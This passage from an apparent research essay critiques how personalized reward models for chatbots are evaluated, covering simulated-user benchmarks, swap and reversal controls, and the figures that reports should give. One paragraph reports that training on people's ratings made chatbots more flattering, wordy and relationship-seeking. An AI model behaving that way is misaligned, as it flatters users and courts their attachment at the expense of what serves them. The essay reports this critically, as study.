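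Restricting the model like this makes it easier to test. As the mix moves from one shared reward to the other, the predicted answer to a comparison can change at most once. The model can therefore predict at most three of the four possible patterns of answers to two comparisons, so its VC dimension is 1. If Bob never made mistakes, two suitable questions could show that no mix describes him. But these methods allow for mistakes through the Bradley–Terry model, so a test would take more answers. The shared rewards also need separate evidence, which has to come from other people.

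### Users who have the preferences the model assumes

The table shows how accurately Xu and colleagues predicted new users' choices. For comparison, it also shows the accuracy of the better of two models that used one reward for everybody.

| Benchmark | Users | Choices from each new user | One reward for everybody | Personalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 9 | 89.0% | 95.5% |
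| HelpSteer2 | Simulated | 10 | 67.4% | 71.2% |
| Reddit summaries | Real | 50 | 64.6% | 70.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real | 12 | 78.1% | 81.0% |

The most impressive figure comes from PersonalLLM, which simulates each user as a weighted average of ten existing reward models. A personalized reward model represents a user as a weighted average of shared rewards, so every simulated user has almost exactly the kind of preference the method is built to fit, and always chooses accordingly. HelpSteer2's simulated users are weighted averages of five qualities scored by human raters, such as correctness and verbosity. These benchmarks can show whether a method recovers such weights from a few answers, but not whether real people have them.

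Thonet and colleagues created a benchmark in which the possible preferences are even simpler. Its eight users cover every combination of three tastes: child-friendly or expert explanations, short or detailed ones, and humorous or impersonal ones. GPT-4o wrote four answers to each question and selected the one each user would choose. Three well-designed questions could tell the eight users apart, so a method can be expected to learn quickly here. After 50 questions, the FaST reward model picked the user's answer to new questions 75% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and its accuracy remained similar with only 16. Thonet and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles may not capture the variety of real preferences, and suggest a study with human participants.

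Having a language model play a detailed character doesn't solve the problem. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o imitate 530 people, using their survey answers and profiles. On average, the imitations ranked four chatbots in roughly the same order as the people did. But they predicted individual judgments far less accurately than is possible given how consistent people are, and they talked to the chatbots about different subjects than the people did.

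Results from real users can also wrongly suggest fast learning. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, raising the number of choices from each new user from 10 to 50 increased accuracy only from 65.5% to 66.0%. The first ten choices may have revealed nearly everything useful about the user, or the user's choices may have contributed little however many there were. A flat curve from real users would be just as ambiguous, and measuring accuracy with no choices from the new user would resolve the ambiguity.

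### Swapping the person and reversing the choices

If Bob's choices reveal something about Bob, they should predict his later choices better than Ann's choices do. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on PRISM and Community Alignment, two large collections of real people's judgments of chatbot answers. They fitted a reward to each user, splitting its weights into a part shared by the whole population and a personal part. In both collections, a user's own reward predicted their choices no better than a reward fitted to somebody else.

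On Community Alignment, where the 200 users had a median of 225 comparisons each, the model was 3 points more accurate than the general reward model it started from. When Eldagla and colleagues set all the personal parts to zero, accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a point, so the whole gain came from the shared part. They then fitted personal parts for 60 new users from 5, 10, 25 or 50 choices. Adding these to the shared reward never improved accuracy, and with five choices it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

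A negative result might only mean that the method cannot find personal preferences. To check this, Eldagla and colleagues simulated users with strong and conflicting tastes. In one run, a user's own reward predicted 91% of choices, while a single shared reward predicted 52%. They also added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong preferences of the assumed form from this amount of data, but it may have missed preferences that are weaker or take another form.

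Their reproduction of LoRe shows that a method can fit known choices closely without predicting new ones well. LoRe matched 99.5% of the choices it was fitted to and 61% of new ones, while their own method matched 72.5% and 67%. LoRe's developers told them that a bug in the data preparation had affected LoRe's originally published accuracies.

Another control is to reverse Bob's past choices, so that they describe someone with the opposite tastes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, with reward models that read a user's earlier comparisons as part of their input. About 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. Yet the models did use the examples, which in one case raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on cues such as what the user had asked about, and ignored which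 answer the user had preferred. The models had about a billion parameters or fewer and predicted new choices only slightly better than chance, so a larger model might respond more sensibly to the reversal. A method that builds the direction of each choice into the model's weights changed 78% of its predictions after the reversal.

Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, measured the benefit of asking a person for eight choices. Twenty people judged the same 600 pairs of app screens. For each person, the system started from the other 19 people's judgments, then gave more weight to those whose answers resembled the new person's. It selected the questions that were expected to be most informative. It predicted 61.1% of the person's choices before asking anything and 62.1% after eight answers. A general model for judging screens predicted 56.5%,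 so using it as the baseline would credit the eight answers with a gain of 5.6 points instead of 1.

The participants did have stable differences in taste, but eight choices didn't capture much of them. When participants explained their choices, how much each one cared about readability versus visual polish was very similar across separate halves of the questions.

Peng and colleagues also had 12 new users compare freshly generated screens. Screens selected by the personalized system won 60% of their comparisons, more than those from any of the three alternatives. None of the alternatives selected screens using the other people's judgments alone, so the users may have preferred the personalized system's screens because it had learned what people generally like.

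Kirk and colleagues did include such a comparison. Their 530 participants, who had rated chatbot answers for PRISM two years earlier, returned to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. One had been trained on everybody's pooled ratings, and another had also been trained on the participant's own. Participants preferred both to an ordinary chatbot and to one given only a description of the participant, but the participant's own ratings added a marginal benefit. Tastes may have changed in two years, which would make the old ratings less useful.

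In other studies, learning from the individual user may have helped more. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) correctly predicted 61.8% of choices in PRISM, against 60.1% for a model trained on pooled choices and 54.8% for the model before training. Xu and colleagues reported a larger gain, of more than 5 points, on Reddit summaries. But in both studies the personalized and shared models differed in more than their access to the user's choices. Xu and colleagues' method, for example, also learned from a large pool of unlabelled responses. Testing the same model with average weights, or with another user's weights, would show how much of these gains comes from the user's own choices.

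### Good predictions from a doubtful model

Even if a system passes all these tests, and Bob's own choices improve its predictions of what he will choose, it may still be wrong about why he chooses it.

The expected utility model that predicted 75% of choices in Ellis and Huang's experiment is very restrictive in its exact form. If each pair of lotteries has at most one level of risk aversion at which a person would switch between them, the model allows at most 14 of the 8,192 possible patterns of answers to 13 questions. Fewer than one in 500 people answering by coin toss would fit it. Most real subjects didn't fit it either, since 75% of them showed at least one reversal that contradicts expected utility in any form. The model could still make predictions for these people because its random-error term can account for any contradiction.

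The reversals might be mistakes. Someone who follows expected utility but picks the wrong lottery one time in five would show at least one reversal about 73% of the time. But they would show three or four reversals only 13% of the time, and 23% of the subjects showed that many. Either some subjects depart from expected utility systematically, or some make far more mistakes than others.

The match rates alone cannot show which model, if any, describes how the subjects decide. A version of prospect theory, which can explain the reversals, predicted the choices about as well as expected utility did. Claude and the expected utility model gave the same prediction for 80% of the choices, and since they were about equally accurate, each must have been right about half the time on the rest. Whether expected utility or prospect theory is the better description would matter to an adviser, because a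 reversal is an error to correct under expected utility but part of how the person values gambles under prospect theory.

Sometimes a person's choices conflict with their own account of what they want. Ellis and Huang gave an agent both the written instructions and the 13 choices. When the two led to different predictions, the agent followed the instructions 67% of the time with Claude and 49% with GPT-5.4. Two agents can therefore have the same information about Bob and choose differently for him. More choices would help predict what Bob will do, but they wouldn't show whether his choices or his instructions better express his values, for the same reason that observing behaviour cannot separate a planner from a reward function.

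In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, training on people's preferences made chatbots more flattering, more wordy and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded these traits with higher ratings in conversations lasting a few minutes. A reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would reinforce these traits, whether or not people would want them after a year.

### When a few choices are enough

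It can still be reasonable to infer a lot from a few choices. Suppose a developer has studied thousands of people and found that half choose the shorter of two answers 90% of the time, while the other half choose the longer one 90% of the time. Bob is a new user from the same population, and he picks the shorter answer three times in a row. The odds that he belongs to the first group are 0.9³ to 0.1³, or 729 to 1.

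Three choices are enough here because the developer has already tested the claim that there are two groups, using many choices from each of many people. Most of the evidence about Bob comes from those people. A check of the inference should therefore measure how well the two groups describe people whose choices weren't used to identify the groups. The inference could still fail if Bob is unusual, for instance because he likes short answers to simple questions and long answers to difficult ones. The developer would discover this only by asking him about both kinds of question.

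Predicting what a person will like is also enough for many purposes. In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) describe a system that generates 20 answers to a question such as what to cook for dinner, asks the user to compare a few pairs, and then recommends one answer. They tested it and a simpler method on 960 people. After ten comparisons, 86% of those who followed their own tastes in food preferred the system's recommendation to the chatbot's default answer. The figure was 77% when the simpler method picked the pairs at random, and 44% for an answer picked at random.

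As a test of preferences, this would be very weak. The system assumes that people never make mistakes and that their reward is linear in 64 features, so it can normally fit any answers to ten comparisons unless the comparisons form a loop. If the answers conflict, it continues with the best-fitting weights. The study also didn't compare the system's recommendations with the most popular answer, so the system might have recommended dishes that nearly everyone likes. But someone who wants an idea for dinner can see the recommendation and ignore it, and the system starts over with each new question. Its task is to find one good answer, and the experiment measured whether it did.

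An agent that buys non-refundable flights for Bob needs stronger evidence, because he may not see the alternatives and cannot easily undo a mistake. The agent will also face situations unlike the ones where it learned about him.

### What a report of fast learning should state

Four figures would let readers judge most claims of this kind:

- The accuracy before the system has seen any of the person's choices, with the best available model of people in general. In Peng and colleagues' study, this was 61.1% out of an eventual 62.1%. Accuracy with another person's choices is a useful addition, because those choices may teach the system about the task.
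- The share of people answering at random whom the model would fit, given the same questions and the same tolerance for errors.
- How often people give the same answer when they face the same question again, since this limits how accurate any predictions can be. Someone who picks their preferred option 80% of the time will repeat an answer only 68% of the time. The repetition should be independent. Peng and colleagues' participants kept 93% of their choices on the most divisive pairs, but they could see what they had chosen before.
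- The number of held-out choices per person, and the smallest improvement that this number could reliably detect. Thirteen or fifteen are enough only for studying averages. Better data exist: *One Adapts to Any* uses 40 people who each contributed about 3,750 labelled comparisons. Holding out a fifth of these would leave about 750 per person, enough to test a six-point gain for each of them separately.
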